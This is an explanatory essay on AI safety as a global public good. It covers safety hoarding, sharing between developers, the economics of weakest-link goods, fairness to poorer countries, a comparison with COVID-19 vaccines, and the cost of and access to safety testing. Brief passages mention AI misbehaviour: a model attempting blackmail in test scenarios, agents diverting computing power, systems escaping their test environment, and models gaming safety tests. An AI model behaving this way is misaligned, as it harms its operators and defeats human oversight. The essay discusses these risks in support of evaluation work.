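The gap shows underinvestment only if extra money would buy a useful reduction in risk. Even then, AI safety might not be the best use of the money. *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025) publicised Jones's estimate, and a commenter replied that some charities in poor countries save a life for about $5,000, while Jones values a life at about 2,000 times that. US agencies apply Jones's method to road safety and pollution. It tests whether a measure is worth its cost to Americans, but does not compare the measure with other uses of the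 money.

Jones told Gilson that developers are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does what is best for itself and all end up worse off. A developer that slowed down alone would not stop the race, and it may think itself more careful than the others, so it keeps going. Industry insiders who spoke to Mills for *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (2026) doubted that this race could be reconciled with safety at all.

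### Safety hoarding

In the five-developer example, whoever paid for the method also published it. Suppose instead that the developer that values the method at 12 could keep it secret and win customers worth another 3 from its rivals. Its gain after costs would rise from 2 to 5, while the other four would together lose the 16 that the method was worth to them and the 3 in customers, a total of 19. Keeping a useful safety method from competitors is called safety hoarding.

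Secrecy can also be the reason a method exists. If a method cost 10 to develop and was worth only 8 to its inventor, it would not be worth developing unless keeping it secret brought in another 3 from customers. A law that forced developers to publish everything might spread existing methods further but give developers less reason to look for new ones. Stiglitz describes the same trade-off in his account of patents.

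Companies also have reasons unrelated to customers to withhold what they learn about safety. A company that publishes a worrying result about its own model may get bad press for a problem that its competitors share but have not disclosed. For instance, Anthropic's 2025 report that Claude would attempt blackmail in some test scenarios led to many articles about Claude in particular. Publishing a safety method also shows regulators that it is feasible, and they might then require it.

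Some safety research is commercially valuable. Training AI on people's judgements began as safety research and helped turn language models into popular chatbots. Companies may be reluctant to publish research on how to supervise AI at tasks too difficult for people to check, because the same techniques can make models more capable. Security is another reason for secrecy, especially where a method would help attackers.

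Some evidence suggests that developers have become more secretive. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former researchers told the newspaper that the company was especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look less capable or less safe than others. In July 2025 Calvin French-Owen, a former OpenAI employee, wrote that much of OpenAI's safety work remained unpublished. Anonymous accounts from Anthropic describe researchers as largely free to publish, though they weigh each paper's usefulness against the effort of writing it.

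These accounts make hoarding plausible, but none identifies a safety method that a company withheld to keep rivals from using it. The embargo covered research on generative AI in general. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* uses an AI model to estimate, from titles alone, how much of each company's published research concerns safety. Such a count does not settle the question either, because it excludes whatever the company keeps to itself.

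Developers also have innocent reasons for not publishing. Writing a paper takes weeks that a researcher could spend on the next experiment, and many results are too small to interest anyone else or apply only to one company's systems. These reasons may well explain most unpublished safety work. Some of this work spreads by word of mouth, although this helps developers in San Francisco more than those in other countries.

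Whatever the motive, competitors may release more capable models without a safeguard that already exists.

Research on self-driving cars gives clearer evidence of the commercial motive. Records of crashes and near-crashes can help engineers make every company's cars safer, yet companies rarely share them. In 2025 Hauke Sandhaus and colleagues published interviews with twelve employees who worked with such data. The employees regarded safety knowledge as a private competitive advantage rather than public knowledge. They also said that the data was expensive to produce and that sharing it was politically difficult even inside a company. Twelve interviewees cannot represent the whole industry.

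The comparison with AI is closest for harms that customers will pay to avoid, such as leaked company secrets, because a developer can profit from being the only one with a good safeguard against them. Customers have much less reason to pay extra for a lower risk of worldwide catastrophe, because everyone would share that benefit whichever provider they chose.

If this is right, hoarding and underinvestment affect different safety methods. Companies will tend to pay for methods that their customers value and keep those methods secret. They will have less to lose by sharing methods that guard against catastrophe, but also less reason to develop them. Some methods belong to both groups, such as those for detecting when an AI agent diverts a company's computing power to unauthorised tasks. The company would want to prevent this for its own sake, and the behaviour could also be an early sign of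 a system escaping human control.

### Reasons to share

A company can also suffer from its competitors' accidents. When a chatbot cannot do a task, a customer can easily check whether another company's does better. Serious safety failures are rare, so a customer who hears of one has little evidence that another company's model is safer, and may lose confidence in AI altogether. Every developer then has an interest in its competitors' safety and a reason to share what it knows with them. It may still spend too little on safety research, because much of the benefit goes to its competitors.

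The American nuclear industry followed this reasoning after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Its companies set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect one another's plants and share lessons from mistakes. Self-driving cars are a counterexample. After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street in 2023, California suspended Cruise's permits, but its competitor Waymo kept operating and later expanded. A company can benefit from a competitor's accident when regulators and customers can tell the two companies apart.

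Developers share some safety information. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced an agreement in 2025 under which members exchange information about threats and weaknesses. Information that stays among the members is a club good, because outsiders are excluded from using it. The full agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot judge how much members must disclose.

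In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models. They relaxed some safeguards to allow the testing and published their results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more likely than its own models to help with simulated misuse, but that OpenAI's o3, which was trained to reason at length, was at least as well behaved as its own models. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of factual accuracy, while its own models declined far less often but gave more wrong answers.

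Publication made these findings available to everyone, including competitors that had contributed nothing. The two companies gave up relatively little by publishing, because the models they tested were already on sale. They still competed in other respects. At about the same time, Anthropic cut off another OpenAI team's access to Claude, saying that OpenAI had broken a rule against using Claude to improve competing products. Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, told TechCrunch that the two events were unrelated.

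Checking models before release would require developers to show each other much more. The philanthropic Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for starting independently supervised inspections between frontier developers, according to Manifund. The inspections would look for dangers that arise before release, such as a model escaping from its test environment.

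## Why unequal access to safety could matter

There are two separate arguments that a lack of AI safety measures, unlike a lack of most useful things, should concern other people. The first is that an actor without them endangers everybody. The second is that it is unfair to leave people exposed to risks that others create and profit from. Either argument could succeed if the other failed. The first is a reason to give safety measures to whoever is most likely to cause a disaster, which might be a wealthy company, while the second is a reason to give them to the people who are most exposed, who may threaten nobody.

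### How separate efforts combine

Whether one actor's poor safety matters to the others depends on how their efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983) pointed out in *From weakest-link to best-shot* that economists had usually treated the amount of a public good as the sum of everyone's contributions. He studied two other rules. A weakest-link good is only as large as the smallest contribution, while a best-shot good is as large as the largest. The table shows the result under each rule if three countries make efforts of 2, 5 and 8.

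| | Summed | Weakest-link | Best-shot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of the good | 15 | 2 | 8 |
| If the lowest effort rises from 2 to 3 | 16 | 3 | 8 |
| If the highest effort rises from 8 to 9 | 16 | 2 | 9 |

The economist Scott Barrett applied these rules to international problems in the International Task Force on Global Public Goods' *Cross-Cutting Issues* (2006) and in his book *Why Cooperate?* (2007). Cutting greenhouse gases is a summed good, because cutting a tonne has the same effect in any country. Eradicating a disease is a weakest-link good, because one country where it survives can reinfect the others. Knowing how to make a polio vaccine was a best-shot good, because an American charity paid for the research and countries around the world used the result.

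Hirshleifer found that free riding does less damage to weakest-link goods than to summed ones, and more damage to best-shot goods. Suppose one more unit of a weakest-link good is worth 4 to each of three similar countries, and each must spend 3 on its own part. A country that held back would save 3 but lose 4, because the others could not make up for it. With a best-shot good, only one country needs to act, so each can hope that another will. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) tested this prediction in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* with players who contributed in turn, and the results strongly confirmed it.

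A country may be unable to do its part even if it wants to. Some poor countries lacked the means to eradicate smallpox, even though, in Barrett's analysis, eradication was worth so much to every country that coordination alone should have been enough. The campaign needed about $98 million of outside help over roughly ten years. Eradication saved the United States alone about $150 million every year, mostly because it could stop vaccinating. Yet rich countries gave very little beyond what the World Health Assembly required, and the campaign came close to failing. The last endemic case was in Somalia in 1977. Resources' *Why We Need to Focus on Global Public Goods* suggests that eradication might well be impossible today, because the campaign relied on help from Somalia's government, which collapsed in 1991.

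Blomquist and colleagues treat the development of common testing standards as a summed good, basic safety monitoring in every country as a weakest-link good, and a breakthrough in a field such as formal verification (mathematical proof that a system behaves as specified) as a best-shot good. AI Impacts (2016) also compares the technical problems of AI safety to a best-shot task, deflecting an asteroid. It adds a type of public good from Barrett's book called mutual restraint, which countries supply by not doing something. Its examples are not racing to build superhuman AI and not seizing the benefits for one country.

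However, a safety method protects people only where it is used. Polio vaccines were a best-shot good, meaning that one successful effort was enough, but eradicating polio requires every country to stop its spread, and the campaign was still unfinished half a century after the first vaccine. Similarly, one laboratory can discover how to make AI systems safer, but the discovery doesn't prevent accidents at companies that don't apply it.

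Preventing misuse comes closest to a strict weakest-link good, because protection depends mostly on the least protected model that is capable enough to help an attacker. Suppose five chatbots could each give a novice real help in making a nerve agent, and only four have reliable filters. The four filters still stop impulsive or ill-informed people, but they do almost nothing against a determined attacker, who will use the fifth chatbot. A sixth chatbot that knows too little chemistry to help would not add to this risk, even with a bad filter.

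Fraud prevention is a summed good if each fraudster sticks to one chatbot, because every developer that blocks fraud then reduces the total. It is a weakest-link good if fraudsters can easily switch to a chatbot that doesn't block them. Cyber defence also has some weakest-link features, since an attacker who breaks into a badly protected supplier may get into its customers' systems.

### The danger argument

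The danger argument has three premises.

1. A failure at one developer can harm people who have nothing to do with that developer.
2. The developers most likely to cause such harm lack safety measures that others have.
3. If they had those measures, they would use them, and the danger would fall.

If all three are true, anyone who holds a useful safety measure has a selfish reason to share it. Suppose three developers have a 1%, a 1% and a 20% chance of causing a worldwide accident, and that the three chances are independent. The chance of at least one accident is

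1 − (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80) = 0.216

or about 21.6%. The table shows how much different improvements would help.

| Improvement | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|
| None | 21.6% |
| Remove one of the 1% risks | 20.8% |
| Remove both of the 1% risks | 20.0% |
| Halve the 20% risk | 11.8% |

A careful developer with a method that could halve the risk from the riskiest developer would protect itself far better by giving that method away than by making its own systems perfect. Cutting a 20% risk to 10% is probably also easier than removing the last 1%, because a developer with a 20% risk has presumably not yet taken the simple precautions.

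When the individual chances are small, the overall risk is close to their sum, which here is 22%. The worst developer matters most because it accounts for about nine-tenths of that sum. Safety in this example is not quite a weakest-link good, because then the overall risk would equal the worst single risk, and removing a 1% risk would achieve nothing. With twenty developers at 1% each, no single one would matter much, and a safety method would have to reach most of them to reduce the overall risk by much.

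Premise 1 is false of many everyday failures. Suppose every accident harms only the customers of the developer that caused it, as when a travel agency's chatbot gives bad legal advice. Someone who uses one of the careful developers then faces a 1% risk whatever the worst developer does. Halving the worst developer's 20% risk would greatly benefit its own customers but no one else. The danger argument then no longer applies, although there could be other reasons to help those customers.

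Between these two cases, the argument partly holds. If one accident in ten spreads worldwide and the rest harm only the developer's own customers, a customer of a careful developer faces a total risk of about 3.1%. Halving the worst developer's risk would lower that customer's total risk to about 2.1%, still a larger reduction than the careful developer could achieve with any modest improvement of its own.

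### Whether the most dangerous developer lacks access

One problem with Premise 2 is that developers with the fewest safety measures are often the least able to do great harm. A small company with a few rented chips may barely test its chatbot, but it cannot build a system that would threaten people on another continent. Only a very capable system could cause a worldwide accident, and the companies that build such systems also employ most of the safety specialists. Blomquist and colleagues accept that most risks may originate in a handful of countries.

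The danger of a worldwide accident is therefore little reason to send safety measures to the poorest countries. It is a much stronger reason for the leading developers to share them with each other and with their closest followers, who may soon have equally capable systems but lack the leaders' unpublished safety methods.

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a group that could not train a capable system may still run one. Developers may also move to countries with lighter rules, which Blomquist and colleagues call "regulatory flight". A government with no AI industry could then be responsible for a dangerous project that it has no staff to inspect. Training inspectors there might reduce the danger to everyone, even though the country posed no threat before the developer arrived.

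Premise 3 fails when a developer has access to a method and chooses not to use it. Safety measures can use computing power, delay a release or make a product less helpful, so a developer in a race may skip them even if they are free to download. AI Impacts worried that governments in particular might put speed ahead of safety for fear that a successful rival would gain a large strategic advantage. The next table covers the developer with the 20% risk and a method that would halve that risk if fully applied.

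| Response to being offered the method | Its own risk | Chance of at least one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Applies it everywhere | 10% | 11.8% |
| Applies it enough to get half the benefit | 15% | 16.7% |
| Ignores it | 20% | 21.6% |

The row closest to the truth probably depends on the method. If a competitor is keeping a method secret, a developer that lacks it may well want it. If the method has been public for years, lack of access is a poor explanation for a developer not using it, and a legal requirement would do more good than another publication. A developer may also be willing to test for dangerous capabilities but have no staff who know how.

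The danger argument is therefore sound only for some measures and some actors. The harm must be able to spread, the developer must be capable of causing it, and sharing must fill a gap in that developer's safety. Sharing secret methods for preventing misuse of the most capable models probably meets all three conditions, but giving free testing software to a country whose companies build only simple chatbots meets almost none.

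### The fairness argument

Many people would still object if a poor country's citizens had no protection from AI, even if they endangered nobody. Barrett tried to bring this sort of concern within the theory of public goods. In *Why Cooperate?* he suggested that protecting human rights is a global public good, because people everywhere suffer a little when they learn of violations. Anomaly (2009), reviewing the book, replied that if the knowledge is what does the damage, covering up massacres would be as good as preventing them, and possibly cheaper. Fairness needs premises of its own, such as these:

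1. People who neither build AI nor profit from it bear some of its risks.
2. Those who impose a serious risk on others for their own benefit owe those others protection.
3. Wider access to safety measures is a good way to provide that protection.

Premise 1 is true of a worldwide catastrophe, which would harm even people who had never used a computer. These people also have little influence over the size of the risk. UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, writes in its policy brief *Global collaboration for inclusive and equitable artificial intelligence* that developed countries direct international AI governance, while many developing countries have a large stake in AI but limited influence over it. In *America, China, and the Costs of the Bipolar AI Race*, Vashistha (2026) makes the same complaint on behalf of everyone outside the two leading countries.

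The premise requires only that some people bear a risk out of proportion to what they gain from it and had no say in whether to take it. It can therefore hold even if, as a critic could point out, people in poor countries do benefit from AI. Many use chatbots for free, and they could gain as much as anyone from a new malaria drug. Blomquist and colleagues mention the view that safe AI might transform every economy and so make up for an unequal start. They reply that developing countries can hardly accept this on trust, because without a voice now they could miss both the early benefits and the later decisions.

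The duty in Premise 2 depends on the size of the risk. Airlines fly over the houses of people who never travel by air, and few would say that they owe each household special protection. The chance that a plane will fall on a given house is minute, and governments regulate airlines strictly to keep it that way. The 1% risk of human extinction that Jones assumes in his main calculation would be much larger. If the real risk is far lower, the duty is proportionally weaker.

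Premise 3 is the most doubtful. If an AI system in California might escape its operators' control, access to a free testing program would do nothing to protect a farmer in Malawi, whose safety depends entirely on the care taken in California. For dangers like this, fairness requires the developer to be careful and perhaps to answer to the people it puts at risk, and giving those people safety tools would be a poor substitute.

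Access matters more for harms that arise where people use AI. If Malawi's health ministry buys a chatbot for rural clinics, it needs to know whether the advice is right for local diseases and in local languages, which the vendor may never have checked. In *The Differentiated Global South*, Cai and Guan argue that including developing countries in AI governance means equipping them to evaluate models and regulate what their governments buy. They contrast this with the easier step of adding a country's name to a list of signatories.

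### The comparison with COVID-19 vaccines

The distribution of COVID-19 vaccines is the best-documented recent case of unequal access to protection. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) provides the figures for December 2021, a year after vaccination began. *Causes and costs of global COVID-19 vaccine inequity* (Ferranna, 2023) provides those for July 2023.

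| Countries by income | Fully vaccinated, December 2021 | Fully vaccinated, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| High | 68.8% | 75% |
| Upper-middle | 50.1% | 79% |
| Lower-middle | 29.8% | 59% |
| Low | 3.6% | 27% |

Watson and colleagues left out China, so the two figures for upper-middle-income countries are not directly comparable. Broad averages also hide how far behind the poorest countries were. Gavi (2023), which helped run the international vaccine-sharing scheme COVAX, reported when the scheme closed at the end of 2023 that 57% of people in lower-income economies had received two doses, compared with 67% worldwide. The lower-income group included many countries that had done much better than the poorest, which raised its average.

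Unequal shares of vaccine can be fair when countries' needs differ. COVID-19 is most dangerous to old people, who make up about 19% of the population in high-income countries and 3% in low-income ones, so rich countries needed more doses per head to protect those at greatest risk. Ferranna allowed for this by comparing the number of people vaccinated with the number aged 65 or over. High-income countries had vaccinated enough people to cover that group by the end of April 2021. Low-income countries took eight months longer, even though they had far fewer old people to cover.

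At first the main obstacle was supply. By August 2021 low-income countries had received 33 million doses and high-income countries 1.6 billion. Rich countries had bought up early stocks, few poor countries could manufacture vaccines, and companies were reluctant to share their know-how. Later, weak health systems and public mistrust mattered too. Delivering the vaccine cost about $3.70 per person in countries that spent about $35 per person a year on all health care.

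The delay led to more deaths. COVAX aimed to vaccinate 20% of people in the poorer countries it served by the end of 2021, and the World Health Organization (WHO) aimed for 40% in every country. Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccination would have saved 45% more lives in low-income countries if the 20% target had been met, and 111% more if the 40% target had been met.

Rich countries also had a selfish reason to share vaccines. Ferranna argues that more vaccination in poor countries could have prevented new variants and disruption to trade. This is the danger argument applied to a virus, and it was not enough to make governments share their early doses. The argument may also have been weaker than it seemed, because according to Watson and colleagues, 79% of the deaths that vaccines prevented were among people whom the vaccine protected directly, and the vaccines became less effective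 at stopping transmission as new variants appeared. Most of the benefit therefore went to the people who got the doses, so the case for sharing rested largely on fairness.

The comparison with vaccines fits evaluators' time, which is rival in the same way as a dose of vaccine. It fits published methods badly because they are non-rival. Even so, a country may lack the staff to apply them, much as some countries lacked the refrigerators and nurses to use donated vaccines. The comparison fails for a filter that stops people from making weapons, because such a filter mainly protects people other than the user.

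In 2020, during the covid-19 pandemic, the World Health Assembly described "extensive immunization", rather than the vaccine itself, as a global public good. Govind Persad and Ezekiel Emanuel, in the BMJ's *Can covid-19 vaccines be global public goods?* (2021), argued that misusing the term does practical harm. If vaccines were really non-excludable, their benefits would cross borders unaided, and the only problem would be making enough of them. Calling them a public good therefore draws attention away from who gets them. Persad and Emanuel preferred to call vaccines a humanitarian entitlement, something to which people have a right.

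Blomquist and colleagues cite another criticism from the same debate, that the public-goods framing treats the state as a buyer or a corrector of markets and takes the existing distribution of power as given. In the case of vaccines, the framing placed duties on governments but barely addressed the companies whose patents and know-how limited supply. This criticism is more political than Persad and Emanuel's, but it leads to a similar worry about AI. A government could pay for a large programme of safety research, call it a global public good, and never check whether anyone outside a few companies could use the results.

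### A minimum, differentiated duties or a right

People who accept the fairness argument disagree about what it requires. The least demanding answer is that everyone should have a minimum level of protection. The COVAX target was such a minimum. Under it, rich countries could vaccinate more than 20% of their people as long as poorer countries reached that level.

Guaranteeing everyone a minimum level of protection avoids a problem with strict equality, which people could achieve by taking protection away from those who have it. If three countries can test the AI systems used in their hospitals and a fourth cannot, closing the three testing centres would make the countries equal without making anyone safer. A minimum also suits weakest-link dangers, where the lowest level of protection determines how safe everyone is. However, someone has to choose the minimum, and governments that will have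 to pay for it have a reason to set it low. For AI, a minimum might include a way to report incidents and someone able to check a system before a public hospital buys it.

A more demanding answer comes from climate negotiations. The UN's climate convention includes the principle of "common but differentiated responsibilities", under which every country has a duty to act but some must do more than others. *Cultural Rights and the Rights to Development in the Age of AI* (2025) explains that the full principle adds "respective capabilities" because a poor state cannot meet the same obligations as a rich one. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) traces how India and other developing countries pressed for the principle while the 2015 Paris Agreement was being negotiated. The agreement says that developed countries "should" take the lead with absolute, economy-wide emissions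 cuts, and only encourages developing countries to move towards such cuts.

For AI, the principle could mean that all countries adopt some basic rules, while those with frontier developers accept stricter ones and pay to help the rest. But the principle combines two reasons for asking more of some countries: they did more to cause the problem, and they can better afford to solve it. Both reasons have often applied to the same countries in climate policy, but they don't always in AI. Norway is rich and has no frontier developer, so it can afford to pay for safety measures but contributes little to the risk. China negotiated as a developing country on climate, and its companies build some of the world's most capable models. A climate treaty's list of countries would therefore be a poor basis for assigning responsibilities for AI.

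A treaty's success can also depend on how it treats countries with lighter duties. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set emission limits for 38 wealthy countries and none for more than 150 others. Anomaly summarises Barrett's criticism that this gave exempt countries a reason to free-ride and wealthy ones no assurance that their own efforts would be enough. The Montreal Protocol on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer worked much better. From 1990 its members paid developing countries' extra costs of complying, and they restricted trade with countries that refused to join. Anomaly points out that cheap substitutes for the chemicals also contributed to its success.

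For weakest-link dangers, the Montreal approach is clearly preferable. A reckless developer could set up in a country that is exempt from the rules. Giving that country money and training to enforce a common rule makes it a stronger link. Trade restrictions also deal with unwilling countries, which sharing alone cannot do. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) calls for similar assistance, with technical help and shared resources for developing countries alongside respect for national sovereignty.

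The most demanding answer is that people have a right to protection. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives this right from the right to life in international law. On this view, states must regulate AI that might threaten human existence, even though scientists disagree about how serious the threat is. Developers who proceed with a system whose effects they cannot predict bear a heightened responsibility, and if people die, states must investigate and prosecute those at fault.

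A right has an advantage over a plea for generosity because its holder does not have to show that the giver would benefit. It is harder to say who must respect the right. Under human rights law, a state's duties are mainly to people under its own jurisdiction. Malawi can be obliged to protect the farmer, but it cannot regulate a company in California. The United States can regulate the company, but its duties to people in Malawi are much less settled. A right against one's own government would protect people better from local harms, such as bad advice from a clinic's chatbot, where that government buys the system and can refuse it.

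### Who is responsible

All of these proposals face the objection that sharing responsibility weakens it. According to Blomquist and colleagues, people now commonly regard AI safety as the job of leading developers and the states where they operate, which supports clear moral demands on a few actors. If safety becomes a global public good to which everyone should contribute, each of those actors can claim that the responsibility lies with everyone else.

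The objection fails logically, because a factory that poisons a clean river is still to blame even though the river is a public good. In the example of the three developers, one creates about nine-tenths of the risk, whether or not safety is a public good. An agreement with differentiated responsibilities would formally recognize such differences. As another remedy, Blomquist and colleagues suggest building up rules nationally and regionally before making them global, so that it remains clear who must do what.

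The objection is stronger as a prediction about politics. Once a hundred governments pay into a safety fund, a developer that has also contributed can present itself as having done its part, whatever it does with its own models. An agreement could reduce this risk by separating a developer's duty to take care with its own models from its duty to help others. A company could not then make up for a dangerous release by donating to a testing centre abroad.

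### Whether safety holds poorer countries back

Another objection is that safety measures may harm the countries they are supposed to help. Gordon LaForge argues in Tech Policy Press' *The Dangers of Imposing Global North Approaches to AI Governance* that the most prominent international proposals aim to contain AI, which would entrench large companies in rich countries and hamper new ones elsewhere. Rules written for the United States or the European Union may also be ill-suited to countries with small administrations. For example, a licensing requirement for AI models might stop a Kenyan start-up altogether while costing a large American company very little. Blomquist and colleagues see a parallel with climate talks, where developing countries feared that limits on emissions would slow their industrialisation.

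Wiaterek, Perlo and Adan (2025), in *AI safety and security can enable innovation in Global Majority countries*, reply that investment in safety helps emerging economies to innovate and develop. This is plausible, because a bank is more likely to buy a local company's AI system if someone it trusts has tested the system, and a public failure could delay the use of AI for years. But the authors work for organisations that promote AI safety, and the claim is more convincing for tests of reliability than for tests of whether a model could help to build weapons, because few local customers would pay for the second kind of test.

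The objection applies more to safety rules than to access. A company offered free testing is no worse off, since it can decline, but requiring it to pass a test before it can sell anything may put it out of business, especially if no evaluator is available in its country. Where a rule is necessary, it disadvantages companies in poorer countries less if it covers only systems capable of serious harm, which few of them build, and if someone else pays for the testing.

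### Whether the money would do more good elsewhere

Even a harmless safety measure can be a poor use of money. *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race* (David Grigorian, Center for Global Development, 2026) warns that public debt leaves many developing countries little room for costly AI policies. The paper is about support for AI industries, but a national testing centre would compete for the same budgets. If a testing team cost $1 million a year, one year's funding would equal the cost of delivering COVID-19 vaccines to about 270,000 people, at $3.70 a person.

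The objection is weak for non-rival measures, since withholding a finished safety method would not free any money for clinics. It is strongest for rival measures, such as evaluators' time, because covering each additional country adds to the cost.

Outside funding solves part of this problem. If a rich country pays to secure a weak link abroad that threatens its own citizens, it is protecting itself, and the money could come from its security budget instead of its aid budget. But money for a country that poses no such threat would probably come out of aid and compete with malaria nets and vaccines. Fairness does not determine whether AI safety or malaria prevention should get the money, because people exposed to AI risks through no fault of their own are often exposed to malaria in the same way.

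Paying for other countries' protection can bring very large returns. Barrett estimates that international aid for smallpox eradication returned about $459 for every dollar spent. But health workers in that campaign had a vaccine they knew was effective and could count the remaining cases. A ministry deciding whether to fund AI testing has no comparable estimate of how much harm the tests would prevent, so the case for spending scarce aid on testing is strongest where a particular system is about to go into use and a failure would do serious harm.

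## Who can obtain safety testing

A hospital or ministry that has the money for safety testing may still be unable to get it. An evaluation requires computing power, people who know what to look for, access to the model, and enough time to finish before the model goes into use. Some of these can be bought, but the developer decides who gets the deepest access and who can test the model before release.

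### What an evaluation requires

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four kinds of access to an AI system. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send the model questions and read its answers. Gray-box access adds a partial view of how the model reached its answers, such as the reasoning it writes out before answering. White-box access covers the model's trained parameters and internal computations. Outside-the-box access covers everything around the model, including training data, source code, internal documents and versions of the model trained without the usual refusals.

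Versions of a model that don't refuse requests matter for safety tests. A chatbot that declines to discuss nerve agents may still be able to explain how to make one, and an evaluator who sees only the filtered product cannot easily tell how much an attacker would learn by getting past the filter.

Anyone can buy black-box access to a model that is already on sale. The developer decides who gets deeper access, and offering to pay is rarely enough to change that decision. According to *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, companies refuse access to internal computations because it could expose trade secrets. The paper proposes secure hardware that would let an evaluator analyse a model without seeing its parameters. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, outside evaluators rarely if ever received training data, model internals or even basic documents about how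 developers had trained their models. Open-weight models are an exception, since anyone who downloads one has white-box access. A university may therefore be able to examine a model it downloads for free more deeply than one it pays to use.

Evaluators can buy computing power, but developers can limit how fast they use a model. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that testers often share a single connection with a usage cap, and that some had only days to study a model before its release, instead of the weeks they once had. Evaluators cannot buy more time because the developer sets the release date.

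Experts can also be hired to do safety testing, but there are very few of them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that only a few hundred people worldwide work full time on safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR had between 21 and 50 staff, Apollo Research 15 to 20, and Britain's AI Security Institute more than 100 technical staff. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, says it has to compete with the developers for employees. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, agrees that few organisations can do this work rigorously and securely.

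Some tests are not available at any price because nobody knows how to build them. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Developers report scores on tests for this, but their models may have learned to game the tests.

### Who tests frontier models, and who funds the testers

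Developers usually publish a system card when they release a major model, describing what the model can do and how they tested it. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards from frontier developers to the organisation that ran it and that organisation's funders.

Developers had run 68% of the 519 evaluations the researchers mapped. Each card had about seven evaluations on average, roughly two of them from outside. The same few outside organisations appeared in several developers' cards, and some of these organisations received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. A small set of foundations, companies and governments supplied most of the identifiable support. This support was significantly more concentrated than it would be if funders had been matched to evaluators at random.

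The 68% is a share of evaluations, so a quick check counts as much as a month of expert work. The study also depends on what developers and funders disclose. Brundage and colleagues note, for example, that Google DeepMind often mentions outside testing without naming the testers, and nobody can trace the funding of an unnamed organisation. The true share of outside testing could be higher or lower than the cards suggest.

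In-house testing has some value, because a developer's staff have the best access and usually the most computing power, and a careful developer will want to find problems before its customers do. But a reader of the system card has to trust that the developer chose hard tests and reported the bad results. Funding is also concentrated, so much of the outside testing could end at once if one foundation changed its priorities.

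Outside evaluators may also worry about the same risks as one another and the companies they test. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, cite research warning of an ideological "monoculture", because evaluators and company staff often share social circles and views about which risks matter. Most deep testing concerns weapons, hacking and deception, and developers give less attention to everyday harms. *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* examined 186 release reports by developers and 248 evaluations by others, and found that the developers' reporting on subjects such as bias and privacy was sparse and often superficial.

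### What tests cost

The best public cost figures are for tests of AI agents. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a project that compares agents, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. A run, meaning one attempt at one task, cost less than $2 on average. Running one agent through a whole benchmark cost between a few cents and $2,829, with the highest figure for GAIA, a test of general-purpose assistants.

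One pass through a benchmark may not be enough, because an agent that completes a task once can fail it the next time. In one customer-service test, agents succeeded 60% of the time on a single run, but only 25% of the time when they had to succeed in all eight runs. Running the whole leaderboard exercise eight times instead of once would raise its cost from $40,000 to about $320,000.

Safety tests may need even more repetition, because the behaviour they look for can be rare. Suppose an agent diverts its employer's computing power in a share *p* of the runs of some scenario. The chance that an evaluator sees this at least once in *n* independent runs is

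1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If *p* is 5%, a single run will probably miss the behaviour, and eight runs have only a 34% chance of catching it. An evaluator needs 59 runs for a 95% chance, or 299 if *p* is 1%.

The leaderboard covers programming, web browsing, scientific work and customer service, so the costs it lists are mostly for capability tests. Prices for safety tests and audits are much harder to find. According to Brundage and colleagues, evaluators and developers almost always negotiate confidential contracts, and a small developer has no price list to consult.

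The available figures suggest that computing is often the cheaper part of testing. One pass through the seven tasks in RE-Bench, METR's test of whether AI agents can do AI research, costs only $140 to $840 in computing, according to Hugging Face. But METR also needed 71 attempts by human experts as a baseline. Hard hacking tests can be expensive to build. Chris Canal, head of the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a test in which models exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. Buying information about one such flaw costs $50,000 to $100,000, so a test with ten of them would cost up to $1 million before anyone ran it.

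Cottier (2025) suggested in *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* that thorough and timely evaluation of new capabilities might cost millions of dollars a year. Britain's AI Security Institute, which also does research, receives £66 million a year. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and the consulting firm Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building the capacity to evaluate frontier models from inside the companies that make them. These figures are budgets and plans rather than the price of an audit.

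### What four buyers can obtain

The table compares a frontier developer with three others that might want a system tested.

| Who wants the test | Access to the model | Expert time | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Complete | Its own staff and the leading evaluators | Its own release schedule |
| Small developer with its own model | Complete | Mostly general consultants | Cost, and low priority for specialists |
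| Hospital using a bought-in model | Usually black-box | Its own clinicians, perhaps a consultant | Information that the vendor holds |
| Government without an AI safety institute | Black-box, or white-box for open-weight models | Few or no specialists | Staff, and no power over foreign developers |

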